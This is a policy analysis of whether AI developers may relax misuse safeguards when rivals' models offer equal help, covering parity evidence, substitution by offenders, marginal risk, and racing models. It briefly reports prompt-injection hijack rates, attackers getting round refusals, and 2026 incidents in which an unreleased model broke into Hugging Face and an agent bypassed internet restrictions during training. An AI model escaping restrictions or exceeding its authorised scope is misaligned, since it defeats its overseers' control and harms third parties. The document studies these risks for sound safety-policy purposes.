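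Even for an open model, testers can reach opposite conclusions depending on the kind of request they use. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 thirty cyber requests with an openly malicious purpose, and it refused most of them, even when the testers used publicly known tricks. It refused none of ten exploit-building tasks that lacked the malicious wording. In biology, it answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the American models. A competitor trying to show that Z.ai is careless could cite the exploit tasks, while Z.ai could cite the refusals. CAISI ran the model on its own servers and cautions that tests of Z.ai's hosted service might give different results, especially on safeguards.

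An outsider can count a closed rival model's refusals, try known jailbreaks and read what the company has published. Williams and colleagues give several reasons why this may not be enough. A company may keep some protections confidential so that attackers and competitors don't learn about them. Measures it took before release may not show in the model's behaviour. Two companies may also reach the same level of protection by different techniques, so a missing filter doesn't prove a model is less safe. Developers seem to lack rigorous ways of judging even their own protections, so they probably can't judge anyone else's.

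A model's capability is hard to judge from outside the company that built it. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections before it had determined whether the model had passed the threshold that required them. If a company cannot be sure of that for its own model, it will know less about a competitor's. Companies' public claims can also mislead. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found that the model scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on a private programming test that could not have been in any model's training data.

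Williams and colleagues worry about two errors, both of which favour relaxing safeguards. A company that overestimates a rival's capability, or underestimates the rival's protections, will conclude that its own safeguards do little good. The opposite errors are less worrying because they would only lead a company to keep safeguards it could have dropped.

Independent comparisons of model safety exist, but they often don't measure protection against misuse. Most public data still comes from developers' own tests, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which describes a tracker by the safety company Gray Swan. In one of the tracker's tests, attackers who hid instructions in material the models were processing took control of Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and an open Nvidia model 94.3% of the time. This test measures how well a model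 protects honest users from outsiders. A developer that wants to loosen its filters on weapons questions would need to know how the rival's model responds when the user is the attacker. Gray Swan also found that protections against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, so a short test could miss the difference between a strong filter and a weak one.

Rivals can give each other better access to their models. OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025, and Williams and colleagues cite this as the kind of collaboration that could support comparisons between competitors. But a competitor clause requires the developer to assess the model of a company that is careless about safety, and such a company has little reason to help a competitor prove that it is careless.

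Government institutes are better placed than competitors to compare models. CAISI measured what Mythos, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could do with their outer layer of safeguards switched off, and it also tested Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as the public receives them. A competitor with an ordinary account could have run only the second kind of test. For closed models, a government institute is probably the only body that can test both premises without relying on the rival's word.

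### The evidence a parity claim needs

A credible claim that a rival's model already offers the same help needs at least the following:

- A named version of each model, with its safeguards and the way people get access to it. For the developer's own model, this means the version that users would have after the expansion.
- A named threat that is narrow enough to test, such as building a working exploit for a known browser flaw. "Cyber capability" is too broad, as the results for GPT-5.5 and Mythos show.
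- Equal effort to get the most out of both models, with the same tools, budget and number of attempts. If the efforts must differ, the developer's own model should get more. For open weights, the effort should include further training.
- A range for the difference between the models, and a limit on the acceptable difference that the developer set before testing.
- Replication by an independent tester that chooses at least some of the tests.

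Developers can easily misuse the statistics, because a small study often finds no significant difference between models that are quite different. Suppose OpenAI wanted to cite Mythos as the equal of GPT-5.5 on CAISI's hacking challenges. GPT-5.5 scored 70.5% with a standard error of 2.7 points, and Mythos scored 65.6% with a standard error of 2.8. If the errors are independent, the difference is 4.9 points, with a 95% range of about −3 to 13. The range includes zero, so the test doesn't show that GPT-5.5 is better, but it doesn't show parity either, because GPT-5.5 could be 13 points better. If OpenAI had decided in advance to count a difference of at most 5 points as parity, it would have to run more tests.

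Test scores are also only an indirect measure of how much a model would help someone carry out a real attack. Human-uplift studies with novices measure this more directly, but they are slow, and a competitor may release a new version before a study ends.

In July 2026 a developer could have come close to this standard for a model about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 at short hacking tasks. AISI and CAISI had each tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and found it roughly equal to Opus 4.6 at these tasks. GLM-5.2 matched only the older Opus 4.5 at attacks on whole networks, so a claim of parity there would have been weaker. A developer with a model as capable as Mythos could not have pointed to any open model that either institute had found comparable.

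## Whether one more supplier adds to the harm

Opening a second model can add to the harm even if it is no more dangerous than the first. How much it adds depends on who uses each model and on the kind of harm. Bengio and colleagues divide the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as effects on the labour market. The parity argument is mainly about malicious use.

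*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* builds its estimate of this risk from four factors. Simplified,

expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

If opening a model only draws attackers away from an equally good rival, all four factors stay the same. But it may also attract people who had never thought of using the rival, which raises the first factor, or let attackers continue after another company bans them, which raises the second. The factors multiply, so a 10% rise in each of the four would raise expected harm by 46%.

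### When misuse would stay the same

Williams and colleagues name three conditions that must hold for misuse to stay the same after a developer lowers its safeguards to match those of an equally capable rival. They don't claim that the list is complete.

- Offenders know about the riskier model. Williams and colleagues call this "questionable", because information about what a model can do may not be public. A terrorist might simply use the best-known product, and would then benefit if its developer lowered the safeguards, even though an obscure rival could have helped just as much.
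- Offenders can switch easily. This is also "questionable". Switching is probably easy in most cases, but an open model can be hard to set up and run, and some offenders already use the developer's product.
- Offenders gain nothing by using both models. Williams and colleagues consider this "unlikely", since research suggests that models with complementary strengths can do more harm together than either can alone, and Deepwatch describes suspected state-sponsored hackers who paired two developers' models.

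The third condition would be easy to meet if parity were exact, because identical models have no complementary strengths. In practice, models with similar average scores are often good at different tasks, so a developer that establishes parity on average may still give attackers something new.

How much harm a developer adds by removing its safeguards depends on how many people would otherwise switch to a rival's unguarded model. Suppose 100 people want help with a crime, and 20 of them would use the rival's model. The other 80 would try only the developer's familiar product, whose safeguards stop 95% of them, so 4 get through. Removing the safeguards raises the total number of people helped from 24 to 100. Now suppose 95 people would use the rival's model. The safeguards let through an average of 0.25 of the remaining 5, so removing them raises the total only from 95.25 to 100.

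In general,

extra people helped = *N* × (1 − *s*) × *b*

This is the earlier formula for a safeguard's benefit, counted in people, where *N* is the number of would-be misusers, *s* is the share who would use the rival, and *b* is the share of the others whom the safeguards stop. It gives 76 extra people in the first case and 4.75 in the second. The two models are equally capable in both cases, so a developer that has shown parity knows almost nothing about which case it is in.

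Counting people can also mislead, because some do far more damage than others. Suppose the 20 who use the rival in the first case are skilled criminals, each of whom does ten times as much damage as any of the other 80. Removing the safeguards then raises total damage by 37%, although the number of people helped more than quadruples. This probably strengthens the case for wider access in cybercrime, where skilled attackers can find alternatives. It helps that case less in biology, where much of the concern is about novices, who may be the least able to find and run another model.

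### What offenders do when a model refuses

In October 2025 a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning an online campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, now prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) concludes that the campaign had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. The wider operation, which the user said employed 300 people in one province alone, ran the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek and Qwen on its own machines.

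The refusal therefore did not prevent the campaign. But OpenAI could not tell whether another model had helped to plan it, and the user had drafted most of the plan before asking ChatGPT. None of the campaign's posts that OpenAI found drew much response, and the most-viewed image on the art site Pixiv had 108 views. It is unclear whether ChatGPT's help would have made a difference. OpenAI thought that in the operations it studied, the popularity of the accounts mattered more than the use of AI to write their posts.

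A hacking case shows substitution more directly. CybersecAsia reports that an attacker known as knaithe tried Claude Code and OpenAI's models, but their safeguards blocked the malicious requests and the attacker eventually lost an account. The attacker instead used DeepSeek in an open-source agent program, where it looked for weaknesses, downloaded public attack code and launched attacks with little human involvement. The attacker targeted more than 460 systems and broke into at least three organisations. These were fairly routine attacks on a known flaw in Citrix equipment, so they show that a weaker model can be good enough for such work, but not that it could replace a leading model on harder targets. *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, a June 2026 article in the security newsletter Risky Business, said attackers still could not simply tell an open model to run a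 whole campaign by itself.

Offenders also move between closed models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) links an influence operation that Anthropic exposed in 2025 to the actor behind one that OpenAI had shut down the year before. OpenAI's ban didn't end that actor's activity. But the actor then used another company that also monitors its users, rather than relying only on open models, which nobody could have banned it from using. Offenders evidently don't always choose the supplier with the weakest safeguards.

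The effort that criminals put into getting Claude is further evidence against complete substitution. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a trade in stolen access keys and accounts. One hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties and media using only stolen keys. A Russian-speaking group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. Its stated goal was to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but all of the more than a dozen routes it tried failed. These people would have had less reason to go to this trouble if open models had been just as useful to them.

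However, a thief can also sell a stolen key, use it to run attacks at the victim's expense, and hide among the victim's legitimate requests. A criminal might therefore steal access to Claude even if a free model were equally good. The attempt to reach an unreleased model is better evidence, because ordinary keys already provide free computing and cover.

Anthropic also found only one case of misuse of its Fable or Mythos-class models in this period. It involved illicit distillation, in which somebody trains another model on a model's answers. The offenders in all the other cases used the less capable Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Either the restrictions on the stronger models worked or Anthropic failed to detect the misuse. If the restrictions worked, they kept some attackers on weaker models, and another developer would have undone that by offering an equivalent model without safeguards.

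The evidence on awareness is thinner. *Dark AI* (2026), an analysis by the security company BI.ZONE of more than 7,400 posts about AI on underground sites, found that over 77% were about getting round the restrictions of public models. This suggests that many offenders still think first of the famous products. BI.ZONE attributes a surge of such posts around the end of 2025 to the release of Grok 4.1, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. But people who use a model without restrictions don't need to discuss how to get round them, so the posts probably understate how many have already switched to one.

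Switching is also getting easier. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that criminals used to be kept from adopting AI by restricted access, high costs and a lack of reason to change methods, and that all three barriers are starting to fall. Underground markets now sell jailbroken and custom models, so buyers don't need to know how to set one up. A state agency can afford the hardware to run a large open model privately, while a lone offender may have to use a hosting company, which can keep records.

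Those records may be the main difference between suppliers. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that attackers held back from using the best closed models because doing so would expose their methods, targets and goals to defenders. He thinks GLM-5.2 removed this problem because it was the first open model widely considered capable of long independent tasks. If he is right, attackers who care about secrecy will prefer the open model even to a closed one without filters, as long as the closed model's developer still monitors its users. Widening access to a hosted model would then add less harm than publishing the weights of an equally capable one. The Takaichi case shows the value of monitoring, since OpenAI learned of the campaign only because the user came back to ChatGPT to edit a report.

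Nobody can calculate *s* from these cases. A company that runs a closed model sees the people who try to use it, but not those who download an open model from the start. Outside investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used. OODA Loop's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* mentions this difficulty when reporting that TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, found Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI. The cases suggest that *s* is high for well-resourced groups and for routine hacking, and lower where offenders want the most capable model available. They provide very little evidence about novices in biology.

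### How much defenders gain

Few figures measure how much wider access helps defenders. One is OpenAI's 2025 estimate that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than to commit them. In every scam operation OpenAI had disrupted since its previous threat report, it also found ChatGPT helping people recognise the scam.

This ratio is encouraging, but it counts uses rather than money. One scammer can use a model to write to thousands of people, while each person who asks about a suspicious message mainly protects themselves. "Up to three times" is also the top of a range, and OpenAI was describing its own product. Before concluding that wider access reduces fraud, a developer would need to know how much money each use causes victims to lose or keeps them from losing. It would also need to know how many potential victims lack such a tool. If a rival's open model can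 already spot scams, one more model adds little protection, just as it may add little harm.

In cybersecurity the evidence is mixed. Risky Business reports that researchers who look for software flaws are getting better at using open models, even those less capable than frontier models. Anthropic, however, describes Russian spies whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected their malware and rewrote it until it went undetected. Responding to each new detection rule used to take attackers time, and this kind of automation makes it much easier. Neither account measures the effect on the number of successful attacks.

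It can also be hard to tell attackers from defenders. One attacker in Anthropic's cases claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies for reporting flaws, while also breaking into and extorting both. A developer that vetted users by their record of reported flaws could mistake someone like this for a defender.

### How much help a model gives novices

All these calculations concern how many people get help from a model, but how much that help is worth is often unclear. The best evidence in biology is a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked without guidance on tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these, 76 had only the internet, and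 the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between these success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If 6.6 of every 100 novices would succeed with the internet alone, access to models might therefore change that number by anything from 5 fewer to 11 more. Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to finish, and calculated that with so few successes the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

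Other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and they finished about six days sooner. The group with models also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis the team chose after seeing the data, the estimated improvement on a typical task was 1.42 times, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. But participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

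By the earlier formula, if models add at most 11 successes per 100 novices and 80% of those novices would switch to a rival, a perfect safeguard on one model would prevent at most about 2 successes. If nobody would switch, it could prevent up to 11. In either case it might prevent none, because the models may not have helped at all.

The trial compared access to three companies' models with access to none, so it does not measure the effect of one more supplier. To find out what a fourth would add, researchers would have to give one group the existing models and another group the same models plus the new one. The difference would probably be smaller than the one Hong and colleagues were looking for, so such a trial would need many more people.

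The trial also does not show how much the models of 2026 help. The participants mostly used models from the first half of 2025, and Hong and colleagues note that newer tools built for biology make fewer errors and that novices are likely to get better at using AI. They warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Real offenders might have more training or better software than the participants. They would also face obstacles that the trial left out, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

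### Accidents

Substitution matters much less for accidents, such as a model worsening a user's mental health or assisting a suicide attempt. As Williams and colleagues point out, this kind of harm is likely to grow with the number of people exposed, so a second developer that weakens its protections will usually add to it, no matter how careless the first is.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that weak protections lead to 2 serious injuries a year per million users and strong protections lead to 0.5. A rival with weak protections has 10 million users and causes 20 injuries a year. A developer with strong protections has 50 million users and causes 25. If that developer adopts the rival's weaker protections, it causes 100 injuries and the total rises from 45 to 120. The developer could truthfully say that it was no less safe than its rival, even though total injuries had more than doubled.

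The total number of accidents would stay the same only if exposure did. A new product that only took users from an equally unsafe one would add no accidents, and one that took users from a less safe product would prevent some. A developer that wants to widen access can therefore defend itself by showing that its new users would come from products that are no safer. This defence doesn't work for a developer that weakens protections for the users it already has. Williams and colleagues think some structural risks, such as changes in people's incentives, might also grow with each additional deployment.

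### Loss of control

A system that escapes human control could cause harm whether or not anyone meant to misuse it. If two models each carry an independent 1% risk of this, the chance that at least one escapes is

1 − 0.99² = 1.99%

so the second model almost doubles the risk. Williams and colleagues add that several escaped models might make each other more dangerous, for instance by exchanging code. But if both models would fail in exactly the same circumstances, the combined risk is still 1%. The truth probably lies between these extremes, and a developer would need to know why models fail before it could say where.

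The second model can also add less because the first has already made catastrophe likely. A reader of Krueger's post on marginal risk gave an example with three developers. Each has an 80% chance of building an AI capable of killing everyone, and a 10% chance of having aligned it well enough by then that it doesn't. The first such system decides the outcome, since a well-aligned one would stop the others. With *n* developers the chance of catastrophe is

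(1 − 0.2^*n*) × 0.9

| Developers | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

The third developer adds 2.88 percentage points, far less than a third of the total. The reader called the scenario terrible and did not offer the small increase as an excuse. Even 2.88 points would mean about 230 million expected deaths in a world of 8 billion people.

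The small figure also depends on assuming that the developers' chances of success are independent and that a third competitor doesn't change how carefully the other two work. If competition made all three hurry, and the chance of adequate alignment fell from 10% to 5%, the risk with three developers would be 94.24%. The third would then have added 7.84 points instead of 2.88. The example also leaves out an agreement among the developers to stop, which the reader acknowledged was possible and which might become harder to reach with each new competitor.

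All of this is about whether another developer builds such a system, not whether to let more people use an existing one. A model could escape during training or testing, before it has any customers. Wider access may add to that risk by running more copies with less supervision, but a developer can't estimate how much by comparing its model's abilities with a rival's.

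## Whether the criterion lowers safety standards over time

A developer can be right that widening access today would add little risk and still help lower safety standards, because other developers reason the same way and react to what it does. Williams and colleagues describe two ways this could happen, even if every company measured marginal risk perfectly. In a "race to the bottom", one careless developer sets a lower standard and the others quickly relax their safeguards to keep up. In a "boiling frog" dynamic, many developers each add a little risk and nobody notices the total. A sudden collapse of standards would probably alarm the public, while a gradual decline might continue until an accident exposed it.

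### Small increases that accumulate

Suppose ten developers each release one update a month, and each update raises total risk by 1% of its level just before the release. If the rules allow an increase of 1% over a moving baseline, every update passes. Total risk is then multiplied by

1.01^10 ≈ 1.105 in a month

1.01^120 ≈ 3.30 in a year

So risk grows by about 10.5% a month and ends the year at 3.3 times its starting level. If hospitals suffered 30 attacks a year at the start, they suffer 99 at the end. The first update adds 0.3 attacks a year and the last adds almost 1, though both developers report the same 1% increase. Each developer can also truthfully say that its twelve updates alone would have raised risk by less than 13%.

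Measuring risk against a fixed baseline would show the total increase. If a regulator capped risk at 50% above its starting level, the 41st update would exceed the cap early in the fifth month. A weaker rule, under which each update may add 1% of the starting level, would still let attacks rise to 66 a year, but it would prevent almost half of the increase.

Lowering the limit on each release would not help much, because a developer can split one large step into several small ones. Five updates that each raise risk by 1% raise it by 5.1% in total. A yearly allowance for each developer would prevent this, but total risk would still grow faster as more developers entered the market. With twenty developers instead of ten, a year of 1% updates would multiply risk by almost 11.

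These figures assume that each update adds risk. If nearly all attackers would otherwise get the same help elsewhere, the increases are close to zero, so little risk accumulates. Better defences could also offset the increases. If hospitals improved their defences enough to cut risk by 10% a month, total risk would fall by about 7% over the year even with the updates. Without the updates, it would have fallen by 72%, but anyone tracking only the number of attacks would not notice the difference.

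Testing would probably not reveal the problem either. In the earlier comparison of GPT-5.5 and Mythos on hacking challenges, the uncertainty range was about 16 percentage points wide. With that much uncertainty, a developer could honestly report after every release that it had found no measurable increase in risk.

### One careless developer

OpenAI's clause is meant to prevent a race to the bottom by requiring the company to stay more protective than the careless rival. Suppose five developers have similar models, and an expert needs 100 hours to get dangerous help from any of them. One developer then weakens its safeguards so much that 10 hours are enough. If the other four may relax as long as they stay 10% more protective than the laxest developer, all four can drop to 11 hours and still comply, though each would have given up 89% of its protection.

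The rule keeps everyone above 10 hours only if developers judge each other accurately. Let *m* be the required margin and *u* the share by which a developer underestimates its rival's protection. Then

new protection = (1 + *m*) × (1 − *u*) × the laxest rival's protection

With a margin of 10% and an underestimate of 40%, a developer that meant to stay at 11 hours ends up at 6.6. It is now the laxest, and a developer that then makes the same mistake about it ends up at about 4.4. The decline continues whenever (1 + *m*) × (1 − *u*) is less than 1. A margin of 10% therefore fails if developers underestimate each other by more than about 9%, while a margin of 100% is enough for underestimates of up to 50%.

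Even unbiased errors can lower standards over time. If some developers overestimate the rival's safety measures and others underestimate them, the developer with the worst underestimate becomes the new comparison for everyone else. Williams and colleagues also expect bias in the dangerous direction, since companies may overrate their own safety measures and underrate their competitors', and commercial pressure could reinforce both tendencies.

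OpenAI's other conditions should slow such a decline. Under one of them, it may not lower its safeguards if that would meaningfully increase overall risk. If some attackers would never have switched to the careless rival, a strict reading of that condition would stop OpenAI well above 11 hours. A developer whose policy contained only the margin would not have this reason to stop.

### A model of racing developers

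Companies can also relax their safety standards without any clause, because they would lose the lead by being cautious. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this with *n* teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, so the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's precautions.

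Skill mostly decides the race when µ is high, but a team can win by skimping on safety when µ is low. The model also includes the teams' enmity, *e*. At *e* = 0, the teams don't care who succeeds, and at *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

The simplest case is one where no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and if it wins it now runs an extra risk of ε. The teams stop lowering their safety when the gain equals the loss:

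*s* × *e* / µ = 1 / *n*, so *s* = µ / (*e* × *n*)

If this exceeds 1, the teams choose complete safety. The next table shows the chance of disaster under the model's formulas with µ = 1.5, which also depends on what the teams know about each other.

| Capabilities the teams know | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 70% | 0% | 40% |
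| Only their own | 50% | 75% | 33% | 58% |
| Everyone's | 52% | 75% | 30% | 54% |

More enmity makes disaster more likely here, and so do more teams, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. With µ = 4 and *e* = 0.5, the risk of disaster is then slightly lower with five teams than with two (4.0% against 4.7%), because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

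Armstrong and colleagues were more surprised to find that the teams in their model are safest when they know nothing about any team's capability, including their own. When capabilities are public, the leader takes fewer safety precautions if the runner-up is close behind. This is awkward for competitor clauses, which require developers to find out how capable their rivals are.

In the race model, promising to stay safer than the laxest rival also has a weakness, because everyone else's precautions make no difference if that rival wins. However, the model has only one prize and one winner, and it covers building a system, not widening access to it. A company that widens access a month late loses some sales but can still compete. A broader objection to race metaphors, published in Lawfare, is that AI competition has no finish line and that AI products have few of the network effects that would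 let the first company keep its market.

### Later models of competition

Several recent papers examine when competitors would hold back voluntarily. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms. Development by either one raises the risk of a shared disaster, and a firm that stops cannot start again. When the risk is high enough, each firm wants to stop if the other does too. Neither goes beyond a certain level of technology if each can see immediately that the other has stopped, but if they find out slowly, both may keep developing until disaster strikes.

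Information therefore helps in this model, because a firm that sees its rival has stopped has a reason to stop too. It does harm in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, where a firm may learn that a rival is close behind and hurry as a result. But even quick detection can backfire if the firms only partly trust each other, because each may prefer to wait for the other to stop first.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of it. Both firms race if the danger is low, but if it is high, the leader waits for safety research to catch up. At levels in between, either outcome can persist, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities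 for a while, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival responds.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker result, in which players race no matter how large the catastrophe would be. Everyone suffers the catastrophe whoever causes it, so it doesn't affect a player's decision about whether to wait. This is much like the parity argument, since each player treats the harm as something that will happen anyway. The catastrophe does affect the decision if waiting makes the rival more likely to wait, which is how restraint becomes possible in Fudenberg and Koh's models.

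*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses illustrative numbers to compare racing with acting together. In its model, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set the share of computing power that all three spend on capability research, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 4.1%. If one lab adopted the slower pace alone, its rivals would slow down only part of the way, and the risk would fall by much less. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from another group's scenario and chose the strength of competition to fit them, so these numbers are not forecasts.

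Gan also considers what would happen if every lab published its capability findings at once. No lab could get ahead, and the labs would slow to the same pace as under a common rule. Developers cite parity as a reason to relax safeguards, but perfect parity would remove one of the main reasons to hurry. In practice, parity is much less complete, because open models arrive months late and companies keep some research private.

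*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that firms in a large enough market race to reach artificial general intelligence even when they expect that reaching it will leave them worse off. It also finds that splitting the same resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed.

Competition can also make firms more careful. In *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), the advantage of being first can cause firms to deploy too early, but a firm may instead wait to learn from a rival's experience. The paper finds premature deployment more likely when the firms' technologies are more closely correlated.

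Safety can also be profitable. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. Competition makes the agencies spend more on preventing such mistakes than would maximize the industry's combined profits. But the provider may spend too little, because it doesn't receive all the benefit of a safer model. The paper leaves out catastrophic risks. A travel agency has much less reason to pay for a filter against requests about weapons than for a chatbot that doesn't embarrass it.

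There is some evidence about how people behave in such races. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a game in pairs. Each round, a player could advance one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. The unsafe move also paid more but raised the player's own risk of a setback. A player's odds of playing unsafely were roughly 80 to 90% higher in the round after their opponent had done so. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, though this result was less consistent.

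The researchers looked for these patterns only after the data failed to support their preregistered hypotheses, so the findings need replication. The players also bore the risks they took, whereas an AI developer imposes much of the risk on other people and decides through committees and lawyers. Its reaction to a careless rival could therefore be stronger or weaker than the players'.

### What companies have done

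There is no well-documented case of a developer publicly using its competitor clause. Williams and colleagues described several such provisions in October 2025 and gave no example of a company acting on one. In July 2026 Anthropic wrote that the situation its policy addresses, in which one developer pauses while others continue, had "not yet arisen". This does not rule out smaller adjustments to match competitors.

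Companies can also lower a standard without citing a rival. In May 2025, eight days before applying its security standard to Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting round a model's filters, and that the few employees who might be able to steal the model added little risk. This may well be correct, but a count of the times companies used competitor clauses would not include this change.

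Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite is the clearest example of competition affecting a written standard. It changed the commitments before anyone had made the finding about a particular rival that the earlier exception required.

The two main decisions to widen access in 2026 are less clear. Both the general release of Fable 5 and the planned release of GPT-6 Astra relied on extra safeguards, which suggests the companies did not think rivals had already made safeguards pointless. Anthropic made its narrow parity claim about Fable 5 only after the release. It is unclear whether rivals' models influenced either decision or its timing.

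A parity claim for these models would also have been hard to support, because open models were still far behind Mythos in July. The 2026 record is therefore a weak test of the clauses, since the conditions for triggering them may not have been met for the most capable models.

### Whether companies copy each other's safeguards

Competitor provisions spread quickly. Anthropic introduced a broad one in October 2024. Google DeepMind added one in February 2025, the same month Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first frameworks, which referred to other available models or tools. OpenAI added one in April. The first frameworks from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had no such provision. Both companies may have copied Anthropic, or they may have reached the same conclusion because they faced the same competition.

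Some changes since then have gone the other way. In September 2025 Google DeepMind removed the line that made its adoption of safety protocols depend on other developers. It kept a narrower provision that it may adjust a model's security if the model's capabilities are not meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker security. In April 2026 Meta also dropped its demanding "uniquely enable" standard for most purposes.

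Companies have also copied each other's precautions. Anthropic published the first version of its safety policy in September 2023, and by October 2025 twelve other organisations had published frameworks, though Meta's came 17 months after Anthropic's. A week after Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, OpenAI limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* confirms that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but finds little evidence about how well these work in the long term.

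Copying a document or an access programme also costs a developer less than copying a safeguard that drives customers away. Anthropic's policy reflects this, since the company promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better protection only if the cost is similar or lower.

### Pauses and calls to slow down

Several decisions in 2026 suggest that competitive pressure does not always override safety concerns. In August OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold. It did so after one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and after it found that Astra might have reached a critical level of cyber capability. Axios reported that a significant number of research projects remained paused until they could meet a tougher security standard. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob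 Pachocki, spoke of the need to prepare for similar developments outside the company, so he treated rivals' progress as a reason for more safety work.

In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause in the training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models after an agent bypassed internet restrictions during training, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Anthropic also delayed pretraining new models by six weeks.

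These decisions put the companies at a disadvantage, and a company that cared only about its lead might not have made them. But they mostly concerned models that had misbehaved or might escape control, and the parity argument is weak for such risks. A company can be strict about a model that attacks other people's computers and still loosen a filter when a rival's model answers the questions it blocks. The pauses are therefore better evidence of how companies respond to accidents than of how they respond to careless competitors.

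The calls to slow down were mostly conditional. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but said an enforceable deal would be very hard to reach. In September Amodei publicly called for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up. Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk voiced support, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the necessary tools. Altman also promised to match Anthropic's commitment to let outside evaluators work inside the company, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

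Later that month Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and does not address how fast the companies develop AI. Audits might still make development safer. But in Gan's baseline, even requiring every lab to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety would lower the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 53.6% if the labs kept racing.

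None of this shows why the companies acted as they did. OpenAI probably paused for several reasons, which may include fear of a catastrophe, another embarrassing break-in, lawsuits or new regulation. A company that calls for everyone to slow down gives up little until the others agree, and critics whom Fudenberg and Koh cite warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms. The companies' own explanations are evidence, but a company has reasons to say that it made a costly decision out of responsibility and that its profitable decisions do no harm.

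Better evidence would come from a case in which a company was losing customers by keeping a safeguard while anyone could download a model with the same dangerous ability. If open models continue to trail closed ones by four to seven months in cybersecurity, one should match the April 2026 Mythos by about November. Once independent testers confirm this, Anthropic and OpenAI will have to decide whether to keep their cyber filters and vetting.

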